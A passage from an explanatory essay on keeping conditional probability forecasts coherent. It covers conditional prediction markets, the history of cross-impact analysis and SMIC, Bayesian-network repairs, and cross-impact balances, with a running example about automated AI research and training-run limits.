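Suppose the joint probability of 0.15 consists of 0.09 for automated research followed by a limit and 0.06 for the reverse order. The probability of automated research without a limit is also 0.15, so if automated research arrives first, the chance that a limit follows is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.15) = 0.375. The probability of a limit without automated research is 0.105, so if a limit comes first, the chance that automated research follows is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.105) ≈ 0.36.

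These two answers fail Bayes' rule if a researcher enters them as P(B|A) and P(A|B), because 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.11 but 0.255 × 0.36 = 0.09. However, the answers are conditional on "A arrives before any limit", which has probability 0.24, and "B arrives before automated research", which has probability 0.165. The ordinary rules apply again once the list of complete scenarios records which event came first. The products for the two orders, 0.24 × 0.375 = 0.09 and 0.165 × 0.36 = 0.06, must then add up to the joint forecast of 0.15.

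If the events are put in order, a later limit cannot have caused earlier automation, but the two could still share a cause. For example, fast progress could bring automated research in 2029 and a limit in 2031 without either affecting the other.

### Why conditional market prices are not causal effects

Conditional prediction markets use de Finetti's called-off bets, so their prices are evidential, though readers may take them as causal. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* describes the site's paired questions, which ask for a forecast with and without some other event, as a step towards helping people understand the impact of policy decisions.

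Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, give an example from the 2004 American election. In January of that year, market prices implied that the Democrats would win 55.4 percent of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards, but only 50.1 percent if they nominated John Kerry. Edwards was behind at the time, with about a 15 percent chance of the nomination. To win it, he would probably have needed a brilliant campaign or a swing in public opinion towards his message, either of which would also have helped him in the general election. The 55.4 percent forecast was for an Edwards who had come from behind, so it doesn't show how the Democrats would have done if they had simply chosen him.

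The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that such prices can even rank the options wrongly. (Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to base decisions on conditional markets.) Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. After trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher-priced tickets, pays $1 for each ticket on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds tickets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a ticket on B can be worth more. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and the buyer will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the buyer will get $1.

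Someone later ran this as a real market, with the nature of coin B due to be revealed a day before the close, and traders did price B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices were badly biased, but he attributes the bias to new information coming out after traders set a price and before the decision was made. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing decisions just before making them. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests rejecting 5 percent of otherwise successful proposals at random, so that some rejections are unrelated to hidden information.

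Hanson's remedies may work for a company board, but they are of little use for automated AI research, which would result from many discoveries and business choices, with no single decision for a market to inform. A market on B given A would mostly reflect what the arrival of automated research would imply about the pace of progress. So would a language model's P(B|A), even if the model is an excellent forecaster.

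### When two questions concern different events

Forecasts can also seem to conflict because the events are vaguely defined. The model's direct answer for P(B) was 0.20, but its conditionals implied 0.255. It may have counted any limit that came into force before the end of 2032 when it gave the conditionals, but only a limit still in force on the last day when it gave P(B). The difference of 0.055 would then be the probability of a limit that lapses before then, and no answer would be wrong. Separate sessions increase this risk because the model has to interpret "in force" and "binding" each time.

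Small differences in definition can matter. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes two markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi settled its market with readings from Central Park, and Polymarket used readings from LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Someone who compared the two prices without reading the rules could easily mistake a difference between them for a contradiction.

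It can be hard to tell whether two questions asked about the same event, even after people have answered them. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked when machines would be able to do all tasks, and separately when they would be able to do all occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the dates for a 50 percent chance were more than sixty years later for occupations. If the two milestones are the same event, the answers are inconsistent. But respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or they may have taken that question to be about when employers would adopt the machines, although its wording excluded this. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

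A forecast can also be mislabelled after it is made. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of its panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute reported as the probability of the scenario. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that an expert who was 51 percent sure of a 30 percent vote share would give the same answer as one who was 99 percent sure. The institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey. Combining the original 23 percent, a forecast vote share, with conditional forecasts would have produced a meaningless total.

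*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) counts two questions as the same if settling one would necessarily settle the other. The two versions of P(B) above fail this test, because a limit that lapsed in 2031 would make one true and the other false. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what to check before asking a question: the date, the exact thresholds (such as "at least 50%" or "more than 50%"), technicalities that could defeat the question's purpose, and whether the source that settles it will be clear.

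### Wordings that fix the reading

With "most" and "binding" defined beforehand, the three questions about A and B could be worded as follows.

| Reading | Wording |
|---|---|
| Evidential | Suppose you learn from a completely reliable source that AI systems will do most AI research at some time before the end of 2032, and you learn nothing else. What is the probability that a binding limit on training runs will be in force at some time before the end of 2032? |
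| Interventional | Suppose that in January 2029 a chance discovery lets AI systems take over most AI research, whatever the pace of AI progress up to then. What is the probability that a binding limit on training runs will be in force at some time before the end of 2032? |
| Time-ordered | Suppose that AI systems come to do most AI research before the end of 2032, and that no binding limit on training runs has been in force up to that moment. What is the probability that one comes into force afterwards, before the end of 2032? |

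Tests that apply Bayes' rule and the law of total probability to a model's answers should use the evidential wording. *Latent Coherence* used this kind of wording, asking models to suppose that they "additionally learn, from a completely reliable check" that the condition is true. The study's software also has a version that begins with "assume", but the author did not run it, so the results cannot show how much the wording affects the answers.

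An interventional question has to specify how the condition comes about. A chance discovery and a secret government programme could both automate AI research, but they might affect the prospects for a treaty very differently. FutureSearch similarly notes that an anonymous donation cannot attract other donors the way a public one can. In its causal prompt, the company instructs the model to imagine advising the person about to decide, to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and to let other people react realistically. It recommends this only for decisions that a specific person will make soon, cannot easily reverse, and has explained to the forecaster. It judges that the method works as well as a great human adviser, based on the model's reasoning rather than on outcomes.

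## Cross-impact analysis with probabilities

Forecasters encountered the ambiguity of "given that" in the 1960s, when they began asking experts how one future event would change the chances of another. Cross-impact analysis grew out of a game called *Future*. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that he and Olaf Helmer designed it for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away thousands of copies as promotional gifts. Each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others. They could also invest in an event they wanted, or in another event that would make it more likely.

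### The 1968 procedure

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, describes how it worked:

1. List the events, and estimate an initial probability and a date for each.
2. For each ordered pair, suppose that the first event happens, and judge whether it makes the second more or less likely and how strongly. Enter these scores, from −1 to +1, in a cross-impact matrix, a table with a row and a column for every event.
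3. Pick an event at random, starting with any that must come before others, and draw a random number to decide whether it happens.
4. If it happens, update the probability of every undecided event. If it does not, leave the other probabilities alone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every event is decided. This is one run, and it produces one complete scenario.
6. Do 1,000 runs. The share of runs in which an event happens is its revised probability.

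The update in step 4 uses a quadratic formula, which can be written as

P′ = P + sP(1 − P)

where P is the event's current probability, P′ is the new one and s is the score. Gordon and Hayward reduced s if the first event came late, so that an event halfway through the forecast period had half its full effect. They chose the formula partly for convenience. It leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and cannot produce a result outside that range.

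Suppose automated AI research (A) and a binding limit on training runs (B) each have the strongest possible positive effect on the other, with no reduction for timing. The initial probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, as before. If the program picks A first and A happens, the probability of B rises to 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.36. If it picks B first and B happens, the probability of A rises to 0.51. Each event comes first in about half of the runs, so the revised probabilities approach 0.32 for A and 0.22 for B over many runs.

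Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. They supplied all the estimates themselves. In the transport study, the probability of fast underground trains rose the most. Gordon and Hayward took this as a sign that changing customs and customer preferences might favour such trains.

### What the revised probabilities meant

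Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, objected that the quadratic formula limits how far one event can move another. In the running example, the model's answer for P(B|A) was 0.50, but the formula can raise B's probability from 0.20 to at most 0.36. Enzer instead multiplied the affected event's odds. A multiplier of 20 raises odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 0.20) to 5 to 1 (a probability of 0.83).

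Enzer also criticised the rule that an event has no effect if it does not happen. If A would make B more likely, then learning that A will not happen should make B less likely. The 1968 program left B at 0.20 in runs where A did not happen, so positive impacts could only raise the revised probabilities.

Whether that rise is an error depends on what the initial probabilities mean. Gordon explains that in some studies, experts judge each event assuming that none of the others has occurred, and the program then adds the effects of the others. In other studies, experts already take the whole set of events into account, so adding the effects would count them twice. The second kind of initial probability is a marginal forecast, like the model's P(A) and P(B).

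The version Gordon described in 1994 addresses both of Enzer's complaints. It multiplies the odds of one event by one number if another event happens and by a different number if it does not, and it calculates the second multiplier from the law of total probability. For the effect of A on B, the multipliers are 4 and 0.31, so the probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.50 if A happens and falls to 0.07 if it does not.

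With only two events, this version always returns the marginals it started with, even if the conditionals conflict. Both events happen in 15 percent of runs when the program simulates A first, and in 12 percent when it simulates B first. Over many runs, P(A) comes out at 0.30, P(B) at 0.20 and P(A and B) at 0.135, the average of the two conflicting values. A user who saw only the revised marginals would think the answers agreed perfectly.

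### A matrix that breaks the product rule

Gordon's worked example has the same problem. It covers five developments in the chemical industry by 2000. Their initial probabilities already allow for the developments' effects on each other. Gordon checks the first of the 20 conditionals against the range that its marginals permit, and it passes. The other 19 would pass too, but in eight of the ten pairs, the two conditionals break the product rule.

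The worst conflict is between computerised chemical research, with a probability of 0.25, and declining returns on conventional research, with a probability of 0.20. The matrix gives computerised research a 0.50 chance if returns decline, but gives declining returns only a 0.05 chance if research is computerised. The joint probability is therefore 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 by one calculation and 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 by the other.

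Norman Dalkey insisted on consistency first in his 1972 paper *An Elementary Cross-Impact Model*, which covers consistent systems of probabilities and ways to resolve inconsistencies. Linstone and Turoff (1975) included the paper in their collection *The Delphi Method*. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) credit Dalkey with one of the first methods for calculating scenario probabilities from a matrix that obeys the laws of probability.

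Dalkey's paper includes a "rule of the triangle" for three events. The product rule implies a condition of this kind, which involves only the conditionals:

P(2|1) × P(3|2) × P(1|3) = P(3|1) × P(2|3) × P(1|2)

Each side of the condition equals the product of the three joint probabilities divided by the product of the three marginals. In Gordon's matrix, with government intervention in innovation as event 1, computerised research as event 2 and declining returns as event 3, the left side is 0.35 × 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.003 and the right side is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.04. Changing the initial probabilities could not reconcile these conditionals, because the initial probabilities do not appear in the condition.

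### Whether Bayes' rule applies to causal judgements

Gordon's numbers are reasonable if we read them as causal effects. Declining returns would push companies to computerise their research, which would then help to restore returns. But the same numbers are impossible as conditional probabilities, because if learning that returns decline makes computerised research more likely, then learning that research is computerised must make declining returns more likely.

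Several developers of the method concluded that experts were answering a causal or time-ordered question, and that Bayes' rule should not bind their answers. Murray Turoff argued this in 1972. Amara (1972) proposed a separate calculus for "sequence-dependent events" in *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis*. Enzer and Alter later concluded that conditional probabilities do not apply directly to causal situations. They criticized the early methods for leaving out the order of events and confusing correlation with causation.

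Turoff replaced the usual rules with a formula in log-odds. Writing L for log-odds, the impact of A on B is

C = [L(B|A) − L(B)] / (1 − P(A))

In the running example, L(B) is −1.39 and L(B|A) is 0, so C = 1.39/0.70 = 1.98. Under the formula, the log-odds of B rise linearly by 1.98 as the probability of A goes from 0 to 1. When A is certain not to happen, the log-odds of B are −1.39 − 0.30 × 1.98 = −1.98, a probability of 0.12. Turoff interpreted this baseline as the combined influence of everything outside the list of events.

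The result does not satisfy the law of total probability. With P(B|A) = 0.50 and P(B|not A) = 0.12, P(B) should be 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.12, or about 0.235, but the formula started from 0.20. Turoff accepted such discrepancies. He assumed that experts' estimates were consistent in their own terms, and let them revise their answers in an interactive program until its behaviour matched their expectations. Much later, Turoff and Banuls (2011) still described the aim as inferring causal relationships, by changing a person's initial view as if the outcome of one event were known for certain.

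Schindler doubts that anyone can supply consistent estimates for a complex problem on demand, and notes that without the probability rules there is little basis for choosing one update formula over another. Turoff's method produces a scenario by settling the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, updating the rest, and repeating. For A and B, it rules out B and then A. Schindler also sees no good reason to prefer that sequence to others, especially in a crisis, when surprises are common.

 

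Mitchell and Tydeman gave a better reply in 1978. They agreed that people often hear the question as "if A happens first, how likely is B?", so they stated the order in the question and kept the rules of probability. For each pair of events, they asked five time-ordered questions, including which event would come first if both happened, and calculated the ordinary conditional probabilities from the answers. The probabilities of A then B and of B then A add up to the joint probability, as in the earlier example.

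This reply also settles the chemical example. Declining returns may encourage computerised research while computerised research discourages declining returns, but the chance that both happen by 2000 is still a single number. An analyst who wants scenario probabilities needs that number, whatever the causes are. The drawback is the extra work of answering 225 time-ordered questions for the 45 pairs that ten events would form.

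### SMIC and the nearest distribution

Duperrin and Godet took a different approach in SMIC, a method they published in 1974. They expected experts to be inconsistent, so they looked for the probability distribution closest to what the experts had said. Experts give each event's marginal probability, and its probability if each other event does or does not happen. The method then chooses probabilities for the complete scenarios that make this total as small as possible:

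Σ [P(i|j)P(j) − π(i and j)]² + Σ [P(i|not j)P(not j) − π(i and not j)]²

The sums cover all ordered pairs of events i and j. P denotes the experts' figures, and π denotes the joint probabilities obtained by adding up scenario probabilities, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. Minimising squared errors under such linear constraints is called quadratic programming. It extends the earlier coherence test by finding a close fit when no exact one exists.

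For the running example, SMIC would set P(A and B) to 0.135, halfway between 0.15 and 0.12. It would set P(B and not A) to 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105. Adding these gives P(B) = 0.24, up from the stated 0.20. (The method would also use P(A|not B), which the model has not given, but that answer would not affect these values.)

Consultants soon applied SMIC. Gordon mentions a 1974 air traffic study for the Paris Airport Authority and a 1977 study of nuclear power.

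### Repairing the running example with both marginals fixed

Roponen and Salo also minimise squared errors, but they keep the marginals exactly as stated. Their experts judge a multiplier, P(B|A)/P(B), which is how many times more likely B becomes when we learn that A happens. By Bayes' rule, the multiplier is the same in both directions, which halves the number of questions. The model's answers in the running example are therefore inconsistent, because they give a multiplier of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 in one direction and 0.60/0.30 = 2.0 in the other.

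With P(A) fixed at 0.30 and P(B) at 0.20, the only unknown is P(A and B). Each of the model's conditional probabilities implies a value for it.

| Conditional answer | Calculation | Implied P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| B given A: 0.50 | 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.150 |
| A given B: 0.60 | 0.20 × 0.60 | 0.120 |
| B given not A: 0.15 | 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.15 | 0.095 |

If w is the repaired value, the total squared error is (w − 0.150)² + (w − 0.120)² + (w − 0.095)². The average of the three values minimises this, so w = 0.365/3 = 0.122. Dividing by the marginals gives the repaired conditionals. P(B|A) falls from 0.50 to 0.41, P(A|B) rises from 0.60 to 0.61, and P(B|not A) falls from 0.15 to 0.11. The probabilities of the complete scenarios are 0.122 for both events, 0.178 for A alone, 0.078 for B alone and 0.622 for neither.

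The choice of error measure has a small effect here. Minimising the squared errors in the conditionals themselves would give P(B|A) = 0.42. Fixing the marginals matters more because, as noted earlier, the model's other answers suggest that P(B) = 0.20 was the mistake. If so, the repair kept the one bad answer and changed two good ones to fit it. In that case SMIC moves P(B) in the right direction, but it would also move a correct P(B). Repairs of this kind always make the forecasts coherent, but they don't guarantee greater accuracy.

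To find judgements that the experts should reconsider, Roponen and Salo compare each stated multiplier with the one that the fitted distribution implies and look for the largest gaps. Their teaching example is about planning the electricity supply of an imaginary island called Soisalo. The multipliers for nuclear power and renewables look reasonable, but the joint probabilities they produce add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

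### What pairwise judgements leave open

A coherent matrix does not determine how likely each scenario is. Six yes/no events have 64 possible scenarios, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so a full distribution requires 63 numbers. The six marginals and the joint probabilities of the 15 pairs supply 21 of these. The matrix has 30 conditionals, but once the marginals are known, the two for each pair contain the same information. The other 42 numbers depend on how three or more events combine. With ten events, pairwise judgements fix only 55 of the 1,023 numbers required.

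Adding one event to the running example shows how much this can matter. Let C be an AI-caused accident with more than $1 billion in damages before the end of 2032. Suppose the model's coherent forecasts are:

- P(A) = 0.30, P(B) = 0.20 and P(C) = 0.25
- P(A and B) = 0.122, P(A and C) = 0.12 and P(B and C) = 0.10

The probability that A, B and C all happen can be anything from 0.022 to 0.10. The upper limit is the probability that B and C happen together. The lower limit is 0.022 because the probability of A and B together plus the probability of B and C together is 0.222, which exceeds the 0.20 probability of B by 0.022.

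A scenario writer might want to know how likely a training limit is given both automated research and a major accident. Dividing the bounds on the probability of all three events by P(A and C) gives a range of 0.18 to 0.83. A risk analyst might be more worried about automated research and an accident with no training limit in force, which has a probability between 0.02 and 0.098. Every value in both ranges is consistent with all the marginal and pairwise forecasts.

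SMIC's objective depends only on marginal and pairwise probabilities, so many distributions can fit equally well. Critics therefore found that its ranking of scenarios was not unique, and Mitchell and Tydeman described the number of solutions as potentially very large. The Gordon–Hayward program would produce a single set of scenario frequencies, but only because its update rule fills in the missing information. Dalkey pointed out that such results require either judgements about larger combinations of events or a more logical assumption about them.

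Asking people about larger combinations soon becomes impractical. Gordon counts 90 conditional judgements for ten events and 1,560 for 40, and warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". A language model can answer thousands of such questions, but Gordon's other reservation also applies to models. In some applications, the method assumes that conditional forecasts are more accurate than marginal ones, which nobody had shown as of 1994.

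### Bounds for risk assessment

One response is to report the whole range. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) turns each expert statement into a constraint on the scenario probabilities. A statement can give an exact figure or a bound, such as "at least twice as likely". Optimisation then finds the lowest and highest overall risk that the constraints allow, where overall risk is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its expected harm.

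Their example comes from nuclear waste storage, where regulators accept estimates that are too high but not ones that are too low. Ordinary scenario studies develop four to eight scenarios and may ignore danger in the rest. For the three AI events, a cautious analyst would report 0.098, the upper bound on the probability that automated research and an accident occur without a limit.

The method requires coherent statements, because contradictory constraints leave no distribution to optimise over. Experts therefore need guidance towards consistent answers as they give them. Roponen and Salo also report that the calculations become difficult with many factors. The bounds can also be too wide to use. For example, a planner told that a risk is between 2 and 10 percent may still have to decide which end to plan for.

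### Bayesian networks and a single distribution

Roponen and Salo instead produce one distribution, even from inconsistent judgements, by adding one factor at a time. At each step, the program calculates the new factor's probabilities given each combination of the earlier factors, choosing those that best fit the multipliers while matching the marginals exactly. Factors added early probably have more influence on the result.

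Where several distributions fit equally well, the result depends on the software. Roponen and Salo start their solver from equal values, which tends to give results close to a uniform distribution, in which every scenario is equally likely. They consider this appropriate when experts have said nothing about a dependency, but a near-uniform result is not always cautious. Of all the distributions that fit the three AI events, the one closest to uniform (by squared distance) gives the scenario with automated research and an accident but no limit a probability of 0.02, the lowest that any of these distributions gives it. Roponen and Salo suggest exploring the alternatives by searching the equally good fits for the one that makes a chosen scenario most likely.

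Asking experts which factors are irrelevant to each other reduces the number of open values. On Soisalo, the amount of nuclear power is irrelevant to energy storage once the amount of renewable power is known, because storage mainly serves to balance wind and solar. A Bayesian network records such judgements in a diagram, with arrows linking the factors that depend directly on each other. Each factor has a table of probabilities for every combination of states of the factors with arrows pointing to it.

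If six yes/no events form a network in which each depends directly on at most one earlier event, 11 numbers describe the whole distribution, and the marginal and pairwise probabilities determine all of them. If the last four events each depend on two earlier ones, the network needs 19 numbers, and the marginal and pairwise probabilities leave four of them open. That is far fewer than the 42 left open without a network, but the reduction relies on the experts' claims that some events do not directly affect others. If one of those claims is wrong, the network will still give precise but incorrect scenario probabilities.

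### The 3D-printing study

Roponen and Salo tested the method in a study of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. In a four-hour online workshop, experts from the military and the research community chose 11 factors, including printing costs, legal regulation and the army's access to digital models of parts. Each factor had three possible outcomes, so there were 177,147 complete scenarios.

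The experts gave each outcome a probability, then scored the cross-impacts from −3 to 3. They scored only the pairs of factors that they thought had an important relationship. The researchers converted these scores to multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

The scores contained contradictions. According to one row, steady growth in the global industry would raise the probability of at least one printing-cost outcome and lower none. This is impossible, because the three outcomes cover all the possibilities and their probabilities must add up to 1. Fitting all the scenarios in a single calculation also failed on computers with 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory once there were tens of thousands of scenarios. Adding one factor at a time took 3.9 seconds on a laptop.

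Under the fitted distribution, there was a 41 percent chance that 3D printing would have little importance for spare parts both in peacetime and in a crisis. The experts' marginal probabilities were 70 percent for peacetime and 45 percent for a crisis. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance of both would be 31.5 percent, and the marginals alone allow anything from 15 to 45 percent. Printed spare parts also had almost no chance of becoming important if the army used printing only for individual items or had very few digital models. Roponen and Salo therefore advised the army to start building its library of models soon if it wanted to print spare parts at all.

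The study's figures for larger combinations are less secure. Seven of the factors described conditions outside the army, and their most likely combination, the middle outcome for all seven, had a probability of 8.62 percent. Multiplying the seven marginal probabilities gives only 1.2 percent, so the dependencies between factors account for most of the estimate. The experts judged those dependencies two factors at a time, so the estimate also depends on their claims of irrelevance and the solver's starting point. A different starting point could have given another figure that matched the experts' judgements just as well.

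## Cross-impact balances: consistency without probabilities

The experts in the 3D-printing study scored influences from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted the scores into probability multipliers. Cross-impact balances (CIB) uses the scores without converting them. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in Stuttgart in 2001. Weimer-Jehle (2009) writes in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* that critics of earlier cross-impact methods had objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgements, and that CIB needs only addition and comparison.

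A CIB study begins with a list of factors and the possible states of each. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) gives 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each as typical. Judges then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another. A score of +3 means strong promotion, −3 strong restriction, and 0 no direct influence. A scenario has one state for each factor, and it is CIB-consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors' scores support most.

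### Three factors and eight scenarios

Suppose a judge gives the scores below for the pace of AI progress, the strictness of AI regulation and the frequency of AI incidents. Each row shows how one state affects the states named at the top. The opposite states (slow progress, loose regulation and rare incidents) get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| State | Fast progress | Strict regulation | Frequent incidents |
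|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | −1 |
| Strict regulation | −1 | – | −2 |
| Loose regulation | +2 | – | +1 |
| Frequent incidents | −1 | +2 | – |
| Rare incidents | +2 | −1 | – |

To test the scenario of fast progress, strict regulation and rare incidents, we add up the scores that reach each factor:

- Fast progress gets −1 from strict regulation and +2 from rare incidents, a total of +1. Slow progress gets −1, so fast progress has more support.
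- Strict regulation gets +2 from fast progress and −1 from rare incidents, a total of +1. Loose regulation gets −1.
- Frequent incidents get +1 from fast progress and −2 from strict regulation, a total of −1. Rare incidents get +1.

All three factors are in their best-supported states, so the scenario passes. The other seven fail.

| Scenario | Total for fast | Total for strict | Total for frequent | Factors that fail |
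|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, strict, rare | +1 | +1 | −1 | None |
| Fast, strict, frequent | −2 | +4 | −1 | Progress, incidents |
| Fast, loose, rare | +4 | +1 | +2 | Regulation, incidents |
| Fast, loose, frequent | +1 | +4 | +2 | Regulation |
| Slow, strict, rare | +1 | −2 | −3 | Progress, regulation |
| Slow, strict, frequent | −2 | +1 | −3 | Incidents |
| Slow, loose, rare | +4 | −2 | 0 | Progress |
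| Slow, loose, frequent | +1 | +1 | 0 | Progress, regulation |

A total of 0 is a tie, and either state then passes. In general, let C(i,k → j,l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j. A scenario z, in which each factor i has the state z(i), is CIB-consistent if

Σ C(i,z(i) → j,z(j)) ≥ Σ C(i,z(i) → j,l)

for every factor j and every state l that j could have. The sums cover all the factors other than j.

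The scores have no fixed unit. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores for influences on one factor by the same positive number does not change which scenarios are consistent. A +2 toward strict regulation therefore need not be as strong as a +2 toward frequent incidents. Scores for influences on the same factor must be comparable, because the method adds them.

The test can also reveal indirect effects. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people may each agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent, which makes 243 scenarios, and only two pass the test. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both scenarios, although neither directly influences the other. Ray influences Helen, who influences Tom.

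### Updating a scenario that fails

An analyst can also start from a failing scenario, move each failing factor to its best-supported state, and repeat. Suppose progress is fast, regulation is loose and incidents are rare. In the first step, regulation becomes strict and incidents become frequent. In the second, progress slows and incidents become rare again. In the third, with slow progress and few incidents, regulation loosens and progress speeds up, which brings back the first scenario and completes a cycle of three.

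There are finitely many scenarios, and once the analyst sets a rule for ties, each has exactly one successor. Repeated updating must therefore end in a fixed scenario, which leads to itself, or in a cycle. The fixed scenarios are the CIB-consistent ones. In this example, all seven inconsistent scenarios lead to the cycle if a tie leaves a factor unchanged.

Changing every failing factor at once is only one of four rules that Weimer-Jehle describes. Another changes only the factor with the largest gap between its current state's total and the best total. In the example, this rule produces a cycle of six scenarios and also never reaches the one that passes. A third rule puts the factors in a fixed order, from the quickest to react to the slowest, and changes only the first one that fails. With this rule, all eight scenarios lead to the one that passes, whichever order the analyst chooses. (The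 remaining rule moves factors one state at a time, which makes no difference when each has only two states.)

The rules always give the same CIB-consistent scenarios, but the number of starting points that lead to each scenario, called its weight, can differ between rules. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes choosing the scenario with the highest weight in each period and treating the resulting chain as the most probable path. Here, the passing scenario has a weight of 1 under the first two rules and 8 under the third, even though the judge's opinions are the same, so weight is a poor guide to probability. Zhao recognises that the weights depend on the rule, and suggests that policymakers choose a rule according to how radical a policy they have in mind.

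### How CIB-consistency differs from coherence

Coherence is a property of a set of forecasts, while CIB-consistency is a property of a single scenario. A coherent set of forecasts can give some probability to every scenario, including many that fail the CIB test. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) warns against confusing the two meanings of "consistent" and adds that the share of CIB simulations in which a state appears is not its probability.

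The repaired forecasts for automated AI research (A) and a binding limit on training runs (B) show how much consistency and probability can differ. The probabilities were 0.122 for both events, 0.178 for A alone, 0.078 for B alone and 0.622 for neither. Each event makes the other more likely, so suppose a judge with these beliefs scores each event's effect on the other as +2 if it happens and −2 if it does not. Two scenarios are then consistent, the one with both events and the one with neither. CIB does not rank one above the other, although neither event happening is about five times as likely as both happening. A alone is inconsistent because A's score favours B, which does not happen in that scenario. Yet A alone is more likely than both events together, because A raises the probability of B only to 0.41.

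A high score means that one state promotes another, but the second state may have been very unlikely to begin with. A CIB-consistent scenario can therefore be improbable, and an inconsistent one can be quite possible. This may not trouble scenario planners, who want plausible futures. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) explains that a plausible scenario is one that can happen, whether or not it is likely, and that planners do not rank the plausible ones.

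A matrix of scores also cannot violate Bayes' rule, because it contains no probabilities. In the three-factor example, fast progress promotes strict regulation (+2), but strict regulation restricts fast progress (−1). These two judgements would be impossible as evidential probabilities, for the same reason as Gordon's judgements about chemical research and declining returns, but CIB accepts both pairs as influences. This avoids the old dispute about causal judgements, but it means Bayes' rule can't be used to catch mistakes.

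Without probabilities, an analyst cannot calculate an expected loss. Roponen and Salo consider methods like CIB easy to use and good for exploration, but incompatible with probabilistic risk analysis. Salo and colleagues are more critical. In one of Weimer-Jehle's published examples, only three of 324 scenarios pass, and a risk assessment based on those three could miss dangers in the other 321. Analysts can add dangerous scenarios by hand, but Salo and colleagues object that CIB gives no way to judge whether they have added enough.

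The three-factor example has the same weakness. A risk analyst would probably worry most about fast progress with loose regulation and frequent incidents. This scenario fails the consistency check because strict regulation gets a total of +4. That is a good reason to expect strict regulation eventually, but a legislature could take years to act, and the harm could happen in the meantime.

### What the scores reveal about a judge

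Sometimes no scenario passes the consistency test. Suppose frequent incidents lead to strict regulation, strict regulation makes incidents rare, rare incidents lead to loose regulation, and loose regulation makes incidents frequent. Each of the four combinations of regulation and incidents then fails, because one of its states leads to a change in the other. Salo and colleagues find it alarming that matrices with no consistent scenario exist, and construct one with three factors in which all 27 scenarios fail. They suggest that the judge's statements may be inconsistent.

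A judge with sensible beliefs can still produce a matrix with no solution. In the regulation example, the judge has described a plausible cycle of crackdown and relaxation. Weimer-Jehle proves that at least one scenario always passes if every pair of states has the same score in both directions. A matrix with no solution must therefore contain at least one pair whose two scores differ, which is common in politics. The analyst can show the judge the cycle and ask whether they expect it. If the judge instead expects regulation to settle down, they have either given a score that misstates their view or left out a factor that matters.

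Small changes in the scores can alter the result, so they are also worth testing. In the three-factor example, lowering the effect of rare incidents on fast progress from +2 to 0 leaves no CIB-consistent scenario. Suppose the judge instead lowers both the effect of loose regulation on fast progress and the effect of frequent incidents on strict regulation from +2 to +1. The original scenario still passes, but so does its opposite, with slow progress, loose regulation and frequent incidents. Few judges could defend choosing +2 over +1 in both cases, so most should not be confident that only one scenario fits their views.

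*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, a textbook by Weimer-Jehle (2023), allows for imprecise scores by treating small inconsistencies as insignificant, with a threshold that depends on the number of factors. A lenient threshold would accept scenarios like the second one above, which fails by the smallest margin of the seven that fail with the original scores.

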